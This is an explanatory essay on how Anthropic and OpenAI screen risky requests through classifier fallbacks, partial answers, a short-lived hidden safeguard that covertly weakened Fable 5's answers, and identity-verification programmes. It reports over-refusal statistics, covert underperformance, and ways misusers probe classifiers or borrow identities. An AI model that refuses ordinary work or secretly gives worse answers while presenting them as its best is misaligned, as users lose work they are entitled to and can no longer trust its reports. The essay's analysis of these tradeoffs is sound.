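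Vals AI, another testing company, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100 per cent of questions about biology and cybersecurity. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI calculated each score twice, once with Opus 4.8's answers included and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures barely changed the score on its overall index of economically useful tasks, which fell from 75.14 per cent to 74.92. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18 per cent to 55.56, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

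The gap of nearly 38 points comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. So the classifiers must have flagged more than a third of an ordinary science exam, as one would expect if they were reacting to the subject.

The two scores also show that the effect of a flag depends heavily on what happens next. With the fallback on, a student with questions like these would have lost very little, because Opus 4.8 could answer most of them. Anthropic's own apps switched to Opus 4.8 automatically. Companies that used Fable 5 through the API, the interface for building it into other software, got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback themselves, so the lower score is closer to their experience.

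Switching to a fallback model hurts users, including misusers, only on tasks that the stronger model does better. A misuser whose attack is within the abilities of Opus 4.8 loses little when the classifier switches him to it. A developer therefore needs a fallback model that is good at most tasks but poor at dangerous ones.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results, gives a rough idea of the loss on harder work. Its evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35 per cent of the tasks, some of them partway through. It passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it handled alone. Where Opus 4.8 took over, the pass rate was 17.6 per cent, nearly a quarter lower.

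That comparison is weak evidence because the diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest. The combined pass rate of 22.0 per cent also implies that Opus 4.8 took over only about 15 per cent of the tasks, so the 35 per cent figure may come from a different count.

### What changed up to Fable 5.2

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July. The company added a new cybersecurity classifier, which flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Most changes since then have made such flags less frequent.

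In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules its biology classifier learns from, with advice from outside experts, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this reduced biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. People could now ask Fable 5 about their symptoms, laboratory results or coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then the newer Opus 5.

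Suppose the flag rate for ordinary users in the first example fell by the same 85 per cent, from 2 per cent to 0.3 per cent. Selectivity would rise from 45 to 300 for ordinary users but stay at 1.5 for the professionals. The August change was a large improvement for patients and students but did little for virologists.

Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, was more useful to professionals. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the model would now look for vulnerabilities in source code when asked. It still redirected requests to write exploits, scan compiled programs or carry out penetration tests, in which security professionals attack a client's systems with permission. Anthropic expected about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions in an average session of Claude Code, its programming tool.

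This helps defenders who find and repair flaws but does little for penetration testers. Some misusers will benefit too, since an attacker also has to find a flaw before exploiting it. If the flag rate fell from 60 per cent to 24 per cent for security professionals and stayed at 90 per cent for misusers, selectivity would rise from 1.5 to 3.75. If the rate for misusers also fell, to 36 per cent, selectivity would still be 1.5.

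For the release, Anthropic also tested the same model with and without the safeguards, which gives an unusually clean measurement of how much they reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent and the less restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) quotes a footnote in which Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". The safeguards therefore lowered the model's score on this benchmark by about 8 per cent in relative terms, although the newer ones may lower it less.

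Such losses can drive legitimate users away. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

Anthropic has not tried to remove the safety margin. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the model's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, as strong, and directs organisations that need more access to apply for vetted access to Mythos.

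Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the current rules. Requests about offensive hacking techniques go to Opus 4.8, and those about dual-use biology go to Opus 5. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning, a form of distillation, no longer get a fallback model. Anthropic still advises against using Fable models for professional biology research.

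The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so a user can trigger one with text she never typed. After a switch, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user changes it back, so a single mistaken flag can weaken more than one answer. If each request had an independent 2 per cent chance of being flagged, a conversation of 30 requests would have about a 45 per cent chance of at least one flag.

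Anthropic also charges for some flagged requests that Fable does not answer. It does this for biology, distillation and the development of advanced AI models, where it says its false-positive rates are lowest. The aim is to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. In mechanism design terms, the charge is a toll that only flagged users pay, so a classifier can aim tolls as well as damage. The charge is probably trivial for a biologist who triggers a flag now and then, but it adds up for someone who sends thousands of requests to probe the classifier.

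Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 now have fallbacks of their own. Anthropic is using "account trust signals" on these models to reduce mistakes, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The company doesn't explain what the signals are, but they are information about the user, which a classifier that reads only the request lacks.

### How OpenAI rerouted requests

OpenAI had introduced a similar fallback four months before Fable 5. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it treated as highly capable at hacking because it could not rule this out. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. Users could see the switch in their request logs and, in OpenAI's command-line tool, in a notice. The checks at first applied to whole accounts, and people who lost access could regain it by verifying their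 identity. OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the two stages of this monitoring. A fast classifier first checked whether an exchange concerned cybersecurity. If it did, a slower model that could reason about the content sorted it into categories, from low-risk educational requests to plainly harmful ones, such as a request to steal data from someone else's system.

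OpenAI tested the slower model on deliberately difficult cases, including borderline ones and some that an earlier version had missed. It caught 77.8 per cent of the risky prompts, but only 37.1 per cent of the prompts it flagged were risky. For responses, the figures were 88.8 and 24.1 per cent. OpenAI had accepted more false alarms in order to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible.

These figures don't describe ordinary traffic, where most cases are easier and dangerous ones are rarer. Experts also labelled each exchange by its content rather than the user's intent, so flagging an advanced exploit counted as correct even if a penetration tester had asked for it. The share of flags that catch an actual misuser could therefore be far below 37 per cent.

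How much a flagged user lost is also unclear. OpenAI ran 11 simulated network attacks on both models, with up to 16 attempts at each. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 10 and GPT-5.2 in 7, so the fallback cut successes by about 30 per cent. But when Irregular, a security company, tested the models for OpenAI, GPT-5.2 did better on network attacks, succeeding in 100 per cent of the challenges compared with 86 per cent for GPT-5.3-Codex. It did at least as well in two other categories. Irregular ran the two models with different software, which may partly explain the result. But if the result is even roughly right, the fallback would barely have slowed some attackers.

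OpenAI also kept a record of flags for each account, and counting flags over many requests can improve on a poor classifier. In the first example, a misuser who sent 100 requests would collect about 90 flags and a security professional about 60. A limit of 75 would catch nearly every misuser and hardly any professionals, but only if professionals all trigger flags at similar rates. Their average of 60 probably combines people who write security policies, and rarely trigger a flag, with penetration testers, whose requests look like those of misusers.

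For the API, OpenAI later adopted a harsher penalty than a fallback, which still gives the user a weaker answer. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers newer models such as GPT-6 Cyber, warns that an account with too much suspicious activity may temporarily lose access to those models and get errors instead of answers. If a company hasn't told OpenAI which of its users sent each request, the whole company can lose access, so one employee's experiments could cut off all her colleagues.

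### Answers that leave out the dangerous part

A developer can also train the strong model itself to give a partial answer. OpenAI calls this a "safe completion". When someone asks GPT-5.3-Codex for high-risk information, the model is supposed to help as much as it can while leaving that information out. For example, it might explain how a type of flaw arises and how to repair it, but not write code that exploits it.

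A partial answer that gives only the explanation and the repair could be more selective than a fallback, even if the classifier is no better. Suppose a hospital's analyst and a gang ask about the same flaw in the same words. If the explanation and the repair make up 70 per cent of a full answer's value to the analyst and 10 per cent of its value to the gang, the analyst loses 30 per cent of the value and the gang loses 90 per cent, a selectivity of 3. The airlines' Saturday-night rule worked the same way.

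A partial answer separates users by which part of the answer they need. This is a better guide to their motives than the topic they ask about, but an imperfect one. A penetration tester, for example, needs the exploit as much as a criminal gang does, so withholding it harms both about equally and the selectivity is close to 1.

There is little evidence on how much value these answers preserve, but OpenAI reports how often its models refused or gave partial answers to one set of difficult questions about the practical skills involved in making biological weapons. The share ranged from 0.1 per cent for GPT-5.2-Codex to 30 per cent for GPT-5.2, with GPT-5.3-Codex at 8.3 per cent. A biologist might therefore get quite different treatment from two models that OpenAI released within a few months of each other.

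### Satellite signals and handguns

During the 1990s, the US military tried to hinder people who needed high precision by deliberately adding errors to the civilian signal of GPS, the satellite navigation system. Civilian receivers could be wrong by up to about 100 metres, while military receivers had keys that removed the error. The civilian signal was still accurate enough for a ship in the open ocean or a hiker on a long trail, but not for someone trying to hit a particular building with a missile.

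Surveyors and pilots landing in fog also needed precision, so the deliberate errors in civilian GPS signals hurt them as much as the enemy. The US Coast Guard eventually broadcast corrections that brought the error below 10 metres near the coast, so one part of the government was paying to undo damage done by another. During the Gulf War, the military itself switched the errors off because many American soldiers were carrying civilian receivers.

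President Clinton ended the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals in May 2000, which made civilian receivers up to ten times more accurate. By then the military had shown that it could instead deny the signal within a chosen region. In a war, a receiver's location may be a better sign of which side its owner is on than the precision he needs.

Waiting periods for handguns are better aimed because they exploit a difference in patience. Someone who wants a gun during a furious argument may no longer want it a week later, while a collector loses almost nothing by waiting. If the delay removes 90 per cent of the gun's value to the first buyer and 2 per cent to the second, the delay's selectivity is 45, even though the seller knows nothing about either buyer.

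Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, used changes in American states' laws since 1970 to estimate that waiting periods reduce gun homicides by about 17 per cent, or roughly 750 deaths a year in the 17 jurisdictions that had them. Gun suicides fell by 7 to 11 per cent, depending on which other factors they took into account. They also studied a federal law that imposed a temporary waiting period on some states in 1994. Those states had not chosen the timing, which makes it less likely that something else explains the fall in homicides.

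The delay does little to stop a murderer who plans ahead, and it can be dangerous for someone who needs protection from a violent former partner today. Both problems would be worse for hacking tools. A week's wait before a model would write exploits might deter a bored amateur, but an extortion gang preparing a long campaign could apply early. A hospital whose network is already under attack would lose nearly all the benefit of using the model.

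## Does degradation screen anyone if users cannot see it?

Covert degradation, in which an AI developer weakens a model's answers without telling the user, differs from screening because it doesn't give anyone a reason to choose differently. A waiting period for handguns puts off an impulsive buyer because the shop tells him about it. If the shop instead secretly sold him a gun that jammed, he would be less dangerous, but both he and a collector would still buy one.

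In Tokarski's model, each person picks from a menu of qualities and burdens. He assumes that people respond to the burden they will face, even when nobody sets it deliberately, as with a waitlist. A cut in quality that isn't on the menu can't affect what they pick. *Duplicity Games for Deception Design with an Application to Insider Threat Mitigation* (2020), which models how an organisation can mislead insiders who might steal its data, makes the same point formally: a signal that carries no information leaves a user's beliefs unchanged. A weakened answer that looks just like a full one is such a signal.

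Covert degradation can still reduce harm, sometimes by more than open degradation would. In an earlier example, a legitimate user valued a capability at 100 and had an alternative worth 20, while a misuser valued it at 150 and had an alternative worth 90. Each unit of value the misuser got, from any source, added 10 units of harm. The table compares uniform degradation that both users know about with uniform degradation that neither notices.

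| Quality | Harm if they know | Harm if they don't | Her value if they know | Her value if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 900 | 750 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 900 | 450 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 900 | 150 | 20 | 10 |

A misuser who knows about the cut switches to his alternative once quality falls below 0.6, and deeper cuts prevent no further harm. If he doesn't know, he stays with a tool worse than his alternative. At a quality of 0.1, the legitimate user can also stay because she doesn't know about the cut, getting 10 from the model when she would have got 20 elsewhere.

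Hiding the degradation helps only until the misuser notices it. An attacker whose exploit doesn't run finds out within seconds, while someone following a bad laboratory protocol may spend months on it and blame their own technique. Degradation would probably go unnoticed longer in biology than in hacking, but it would also waste more of a legitimate biologist's time.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

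The one well-documented case targeted competitors' AI development, not biological weapons or hacking. The system card, a safety document that Anthropic published with Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, described a hidden safeguard as well as the visible fallbacks. The safeguard covered requests about developing frontier language models, such as designing the chips or building the systems used to train them. Anthropic was concerned about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous models without comparable safeguards. It also noted that its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models.

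*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a critical essay published the next day, reproduces the original passage. According to the passage, Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively, and the user would not be told. Anthropic named three possible methods: changing the prompt, using steering vectors (which push a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs), and fine-tuning a small number of parameters. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

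The launch announcement omitted this safeguard, although it listed the others and included a promise to tell users about every fallback. Readers of the system card could learn that the policy existed, but not whether it had affected a particular answer.

Critics objected within hours (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Some objected to the secrecy, including Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who called the approach "shockingly hostile" (The Decoder, *Claude Fable 5*). Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was letting itself use the best model for AI research while sabotaging everyone else who tried.

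Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy within two days. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's statement that flagged requests would now fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 and that users would be notified each time. This change addressed the objection to secrecy but not Howard's, because the restriction stayed in place. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop it altogether. By contrast, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, considers Anthropic's reasons for not helping competitors legitimate, but hiding the restriction a serious mistake.

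### The case for hiding a safeguard

Anthropic explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. The company said an invisible one can be targeted more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

Hiding degradation makes a classifier's misses harder to exploit. Suppose a narrow classifier misses 10 per cent of the requests it is meant to catch, and a misuser words the same request in 20 ways. If each wording has an independent chance of getting through, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one does. To cut that chance to 10 per cent, the developer would need a classifier that misses only about one request in 200, and it would flag many more harmless requests. Hiding the safeguard doesn't change the misuser's chance of getting a full answer, but he has to work out which of the 20 answers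 it is, whereas a visible safeguard would show him.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* makes a similar point about automated attacks, many of which improve by trial and error and need a clear sign of success or failure. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) goes further than weakening answers. It proposes responding to detected attacks with harmless decoys that look like the dangerous information the attacker wanted, because attackers learn from plain refusals.

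Readers of the essay disagreed about how long the degradation would stay secret. One argued that a well-funded laboratory would soon learn to recognise weakened answers and treat them as refusals. Another replied that weakened answers are harder to recognise if even the full model gives its best answers only some of the time, and that many suspicious requests would draw the developer's attention. The safeguard was withdrawn too soon to show who was right.

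The prediction about false positives has some support. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives. One reader of the essay had already been moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper.

Another question in the essay is why Anthropic didn't use hidden degradation against hackers if hiding it works better. Fable 5 could have pretended to search a program for flaws and reported only trivial ones, and an attacker would have struggled to tell this from an honest search that found little. Judging by Anthropic's explanation, hiding was partly a way to save time on a new kind of safeguard. For hacking and biology, Anthropic had built classifiers that it was willing to let people probe.

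### What a notice is for

The reader checking the mathematics wrote that the weaker model's work was good, and that only the notice revealed the switch. A user who is flagged by mistake can't report it if she can't tell it happened. The essay argues that user complaints helped make Anthropic's earlier classifiers more precise, and that a hidden safeguard could also grow in scope without anyone outside the company noticing.

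Outside testers would have a similar problem. They could score Fable 5 with and without its visible refusals, but nobody can isolate the effect of hidden degradation. Another reader pointed out that if an independent test scored the model lower than Anthropic did, the company could blame the difference on a safeguard.

A legitimate user also learns from a notice that she can apply for better access. Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* opens with a parent who, tired of a toddler's demands for raisins, told her there were none left instead of that she couldn't have any more. A child who believes this has no reason to ask what she would have to do to get some. Similarly, a penetration tester who thinks a model is bad at writing exploits won't prove her identity to get a better answer. She may give up or switch to another company's model.

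OpenAI came close to this problem when it began rerouting suspected hacking requests away from GPT-5.3-Codex, because some of its products could not yet display a notice. Until the notices arrived, some of the people who needed Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's verified route, had no obvious way to learn that they needed it. In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a customer quoted a company statement that the notices would link to the application for that route. The same customer suspected OpenAI of quietly testing different models on users. The gap was partial, because the rerouting still showed up in request logs, and temporary, with OpenAI saying that the notices would reach the remaining products within days. OpenAI also asked users to report requests rerouted by mistake.

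### Wrong answers that people believe

A user who knows that an answer is weak can check it, ask a colleague or use another tool. Suppose a hospital's security team asks a model to look for flaws in the hospital's software, and a hidden safeguard makes the model report two minor flaws and miss eight serious ones. The team may repair the two and conclude that the software is safe. A biologist who gets the wrong heating time for inactivating a virus could take live virus out of containment.

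A wrong answer that somebody acts on can have negative value, which the formula for a user's payoff, qv − c, leaves out because quality, q, never falls below zero. Suppose a good answer is worth 100 to the biologist and a wrong one is worth −1,000 if she believes it. If one answer in ten is wrong and she believes them all, the average answer is worth −10, and she would be better off without the model.

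Anthropic expected the safeguard to make Fable 5 less effective but otherwise change its behaviour little, and said that the model would still respond helpfully. It did not say that the model would give wrong answers. But a developer may not be able to make a model less effective without also affecting its behaviour in other ways. According to Anthropic's system card, early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures.

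Even experts can find it hard to spot a bad answer. Chemists who tested Claude Mythos 5 for Anthropic found that it presented calculated figures with the same confidence whether it had sourced them, estimated them or made them up. They could tell the difference only by recalculating the figures. Those errors weren't deliberate, but deliberate ones would be no easier to find. Suppose a chemist asks 100 questions, two of the answers are deliberately weakened, and each answer takes half an hour to check. If a notice marks each weakened answer, she can check both in an hour, but without notices she would need 50 hours to be sure of finding them.

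Hidden degradation also conflicts with *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave. *Claude's Constitution* tells Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is holding back. Claude may keep its reasons to itself, but it should not present a deliberately worse answer as its best.

### What suspicion costs everyone else

A user decides whether to rely on a model according to what she believes about its quality. Suppose she thinks there is a probability p that any given answer has been secretly cut to quality q. The quality she expects is then

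1 − p(1 − q).

Suppose a weakened answer loses 40 per cent of its value, so q is 0.6. If Anthropic was right to estimate that the safeguard affected 0.03 per cent of traffic, it reduced the value of the average answer by about 0.012 per cent. But an AI researcher who can't tell whether her work counts as frontier development might put p at 20 per cent. She then expects a quality of 0.92, a loss of 8 per cent, which is more than 600 times the average loss. If she values the full model at 100 and a competing model that she trusts at 95, she will switch, even if Anthropic has never weakened one of her answers. She would switch at any p above one in eight.

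Uncertainty about hidden degradation seems to have made some AI safety researchers very hesitant to use Fable 5. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that almost none of the author's friends in the field could tell whether their research would trigger the safeguard. This was an informal survey in the first 24 hours, so it shows how quickly suspicion can spread, but not how many customers Anthropic would have lost.

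Because Anthropic had announced the policy, it could also have deterred some of the intended targets. A competitor that knows it is building a frontier model will estimate a much higher p than a student will, and to that extent the announcement restored some screening. But this screening depended on users' guesses, and people doing permitted work close to the boundary also had reason to guess high. A completely secret policy would have avoided this suspicion until someone found out. One reader of the essay thought that a secret policy would have alienated some of Anthropic's own researchers, and that a leak would have damaged the company's reputation far more than the announcement did.

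Making the safeguard visible did not bring p back to zero for everyone. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, had written in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could not trust the best model in the world to work in his own field. After the reversal, he added that Anthropic had addressed a key concern but had not fully restored trust. A user who sees no notice still has to take the company's word that nothing has been held back. Tokarski describes a similar problem with affordable housing lotteries, where applicants who suspect that officials faked the draw have called for waitlists instead.

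## What does an identity check add to a burden?

Telling legitimate users that a model has held something back is most useful if they can then prove who they are. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Anthropic's Claude Code about new settings in Git, a program that tracks changes to code. Claude Code blocked the question as a cybersecurity risk, and the error message linked to an application for the company's verification programme.

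Applying for access through an identity check takes effort, such as filling in forms and photographing a passport. It also requires evidence, which some applicants can't produce. Finally, it exposes users, because a developer that knows a user's name can ban her or help the police find her.

The effort of completing an identity check is a pure ordeal, so on its own it can't keep out misusers who value access more than legitimate users do. But having to provide evidence and reveal their identity can burden misusers more than legitimate users. A gang is less likely than a security firm to have a professional accreditation, and it has more to fear from being identified.

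Suppose a legitimate user values a capability at 100, a misuser values it at 150, and neither has a useful alternative. The effort of applying is a burden of 10 for each. If the misuser applies under his own name, there is a 20 per cent chance that the police trace his attack back to him, which would mean a loss of 1,000. His expected punishment is 200, so his total burden is 210. This exceeds the 150 he would gain, so he stays away. The legitimate user bears a burden of only 10 and keeps a net gain of 90. The risk of being traced creates a difference in burden between the two users that an ordinary ordeal lacks.

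### The price of someone else's identity

The misuser doesn't have to apply under his own name, however. If he can use someone else's identity, his cost is

c = the smaller of (effort + expected punishment) and (price of another identity).

The price covers everything he needs to pass as the other person, including his time. The table shows what he does at different prices when the effort of applying honestly is 10.

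| Expected punishment | Price of another identity | His cost | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 40 | Applies under his own name |
| 200 | 60 | 60 | Uses another identity |
| 2,000 | 60 | 60 | Uses another identity |
| 200 | 160 | 160 | Stays away |

The price of another identity limits how much a developer can deter a misuser. Once he uses another name, a harsher punishment makes no difference to him, and an investigation may lead to the person whose name he used. Requiring more effort doesn't help either. If the developer raised the required effort from 10 to 90, the misuser would still pay 60, but the legitimate user's rent would fall from 90 to 10. A ban has the same limit, since a banned misuser can return by buying another identity.

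The developer can therefore deter only misusers who would gain less from access than another identity costs. To deter more, it has to ask for things that are hard to borrow. OpenAI requires individual applicants to its cybersecurity programme to have a physical security key, a small device that holds a sign-in credential nobody can copy. Someone who steals a password can't use the account without the device, though the account holder could still lend the device to someone else.

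Anthropic has shortened the time that a stolen credential stays useful. The hackers linked to ShinyHunters used a stolen API key for about three weeks. Organisations in Anthropic's verification programme have to replace their keys at least every seven days, so a thief would have to steal another key after at most a week. From 15 December 2026, the programme will no longer allow such keys even in its lowest tier.

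The ceiling affects some misusers more than others. A state can probably afford almost any identity, while an extremist with $1,000 may not be able to afford one that costs $2,000. The extremist would then have to apply under his own name, and if he is willing to die for his cause, the threat of prison won't stop him. Only a demand for credentials he doesn't have might stop him. Exposure is likely to work best on criminals who want to enjoy their profits and live where the police can reach them.

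Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's guide to its cybersecurity programme reports how often applicants use false or borrowed identities, so it is hard to estimate the most an identity check could add.

### Tests that impostors sometimes pass

*Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) models checks that people can pass even when their claims are false. In one example, a seller offers a student discount and asks buyers for proof, such as a student card. In the model, a person makes a claim about herself, the designer chooses a test for that claim, and her chance of passing depends on who she really is.

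They assume that anyone can fail on purpose, for example by leaving a question blank. Suppose security professionals have a certificate and gangs don't. A developer can reserve access for people who show the certificate, but it can't reserve anything for people who lack one, because professionals could choose not to show theirs. Similarly, a developer can ask for proof of a legitimate job but can't expect a misuser to provide proof of his plans.

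The best test depends on what the applicant claims to be. A business registration number might separate hospitals from impostors quite well but do little to identify a penetration-testing firm, since anyone can register a company. Ball and Kattwinkel call a test more "discerning" for a kind of applicant if that kind does better on it, relative to everyone else, than on the alternative. They proved that if every kind of applicant has a most discerning test, the designer loses nothing by always giving applicants the most discerning test for the kind they claim to be.

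Even a weak test would be almost perfect if the designer could punish failure without limit. Suppose a check catches only one false claim in ten. A misuser who values access at 150 can expect to gain 135 by lying, so a fine of more than 1,350 for each lie caught would deter him. A legitimate user who always passes would never pay it. But Ball and Kattwinkel assume that applicants can walk away after a failed test, which is roughly true of applicants to an AI developer too. The developer can turn a misuser down but can't fine him. It might report him to the police, but they could act only if they knew who he was.

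If failing an identity check carries no penalty, a misuser has no reason not to try, but requiring a small amount of effort to apply can deter him. Suppose access is worth 150 to a misuser and 100 to a legitimate user, and applying takes effort equivalent to a loss of 20. A misuser with a 10 per cent chance of passing expects to gain only 15, so he does not apply. A legitimate user with a 95 per cent chance expects to gain 95, which leaves 75 after the effort. Without the check, the same effort would deter neither of them. Effort can therefore help screen out misusers when combined with a check, even though it fails alone. Similarly, the application process for Indonesian welfare deterred better-off households mainly because they expected to be rejected.

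Being able to reapply doesn't help him if no single attempt is worth the effort. But if the effort fell to 10, each attempt would be worth making, and he could keep trying until he got in. That would take ten attempts on average if the results were independent. In practice, someone who lacks a required document will probably fail every time.

Ball and Kattwinkel also studied a seller that uses imperfect checks to charge different groups different prices. As the checks become more accurate, the most she can earn rises steadily from what she could earn with no checks to what she could earn if she knew everything about her customers, so even an imperfect check helps. In their model, though, the seller has the most trouble telling apart people who are most alike. A trained insider who plans an attack has the same genuine documents as his colleagues, so he passes any test that they pass.

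### Matching the check to the answer

Wybitul proposed in 2025 that developers vary the check according to what the user asks for. Experts would sort a field's knowledge into categories by risk. In a biology example, anyone could read basic facts, but users would have to show identification to get gene-editing protocols and a biosafety certificate to get information about viral surface proteins. The model would refuse requests in the restricted categories until the user passed the required check.

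Wybitul says existing services can confirm a person's identity for less than $2, and expects such checks to help mainly by leaving a record for investigators and deterring misuse. The identity check would therefore work through exposure, and the biosafety certificate would add evidence.

If the developer asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse, legitimate users can gain but not lose, because they can either prove who they are or accept the refusal. Some users do lose if the developer also requires verification for answers it used to give without it. Wybitul estimates that this loss would be small in biology, since even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only about 0.85 per cent of requests. Like the average fallback rate for Claude Fable 5, this figure does not show how much of the burden would fall on a few professions.

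Wybitul did not test the proposal, and it depends on a classifier that can recognise the categories. But the programmes developers built in 2026 follow much the same plan.

### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and an invitation-only programme for researchers who needed more capable or less restricted models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that in April OpenAI added tiers for people willing to do more to prove they were defenders. The programme is now called Daybreak Access and has two tiers, Blue and Red.

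Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as analysing malware or responding to an attack. Organisations can apply, as can adults with a paid account. An individual has to secure her account, register a physical key and then verify her identity. OpenAI also considers the risks, what the applicant plans to do and whether she can help strengthen cybersecurity more widely. If it approves her, some models will refuse fewer of her requests, but GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's leading general model, keeps its standard safeguards.

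Daybreak Red also covers penetration testing and writing exploits. Only businesses and other organisations can apply, and they face stricter verification. Members get fewer refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rates as critical, its higher risk level for cybersecurity, requires separate approval. The organisation also has to list the internet addresses it will connect from, so a stolen credential is less useful elsewhere.

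OpenAI's guide doesn't include the review time or the number of members. Neither tier allows members to test systems without permission or pass their access on to customers, and some safeguards remain even in Red. If a member loses API access because of suspicious activity, she can appeal to get it back before a seven-day period ends.

In biology, OpenAI puts much of the responsibility on institutions. Only organisations can apply through its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* form. The applicant must prove her identity, affiliation and authority to act for the organisation, and the proposed research must fit the organisation's mission. The organisation must also name someone to watch for insider threats and must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. Again, the form gives no review time or number of places.

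If someone uses an organisation's credentials to break the rules and a third party suffers a loss, the organisation must cover OpenAI's liability, unless it is a public body that cannot legally agree to this. A university therefore has a financial reason to check on its own researchers, whom it knows far better than OpenAI does. This requirement is one of the few parts of any programme aimed at trained insiders, though it could also make a cautious university reluctant to apply.

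OpenAI has a separate route to GPT-Rosalind, its most capable model for biology. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes less restricted services for selected institutions that already have contracts with the company. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for legitimate researchers.

### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic began by choosing who could use Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, it gave access to about 50 partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June, from over 15 countries. Each had to meet security requirements, and Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such capabilities.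 Glasswing's roughly 200 partners were at most about one in a thousand of that number.

Other security professionals could apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which at first reduced the safeguards only on weaker models. Since October, it has offered three tiers, all of which include Claude Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version of Fable 5.2.

| Tier | Who may apply | Work allowed | Target review time | Users |
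|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Two days | No default limit |
| Red Team | Organisations | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Two weeks, currently longer | Up to 75 per organisation |
| Specialized | Organisations | Testing critical systems such as power grids | None | Up to 25 per organisation |

An individual who applies for Defense Access needs a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and confirms that it has certain security controls.

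Red Team Access requires more evidence, and the kind depends on what the applicant claims to be. An established testing firm can show an accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year and have two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A gang posing as a small firm would have to plan at least a year ahead or take over an existing one. This is close to what Ball and Kattwinkel recommend, which is to match tests to claims.

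Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. Glasswing members move into this tier without a new review for current models.

An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives reasons the company might reject a genuine security organisation. For example, a government might force the organisation to share its access, or the organisation might mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These reasons concern what could happen to the capability after Anthropic has correctly identified the user.

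No tier allows extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage or election interference. The ordinary safeguards on biology still apply to members. Anthropic's guide doesn't include the total number of members.

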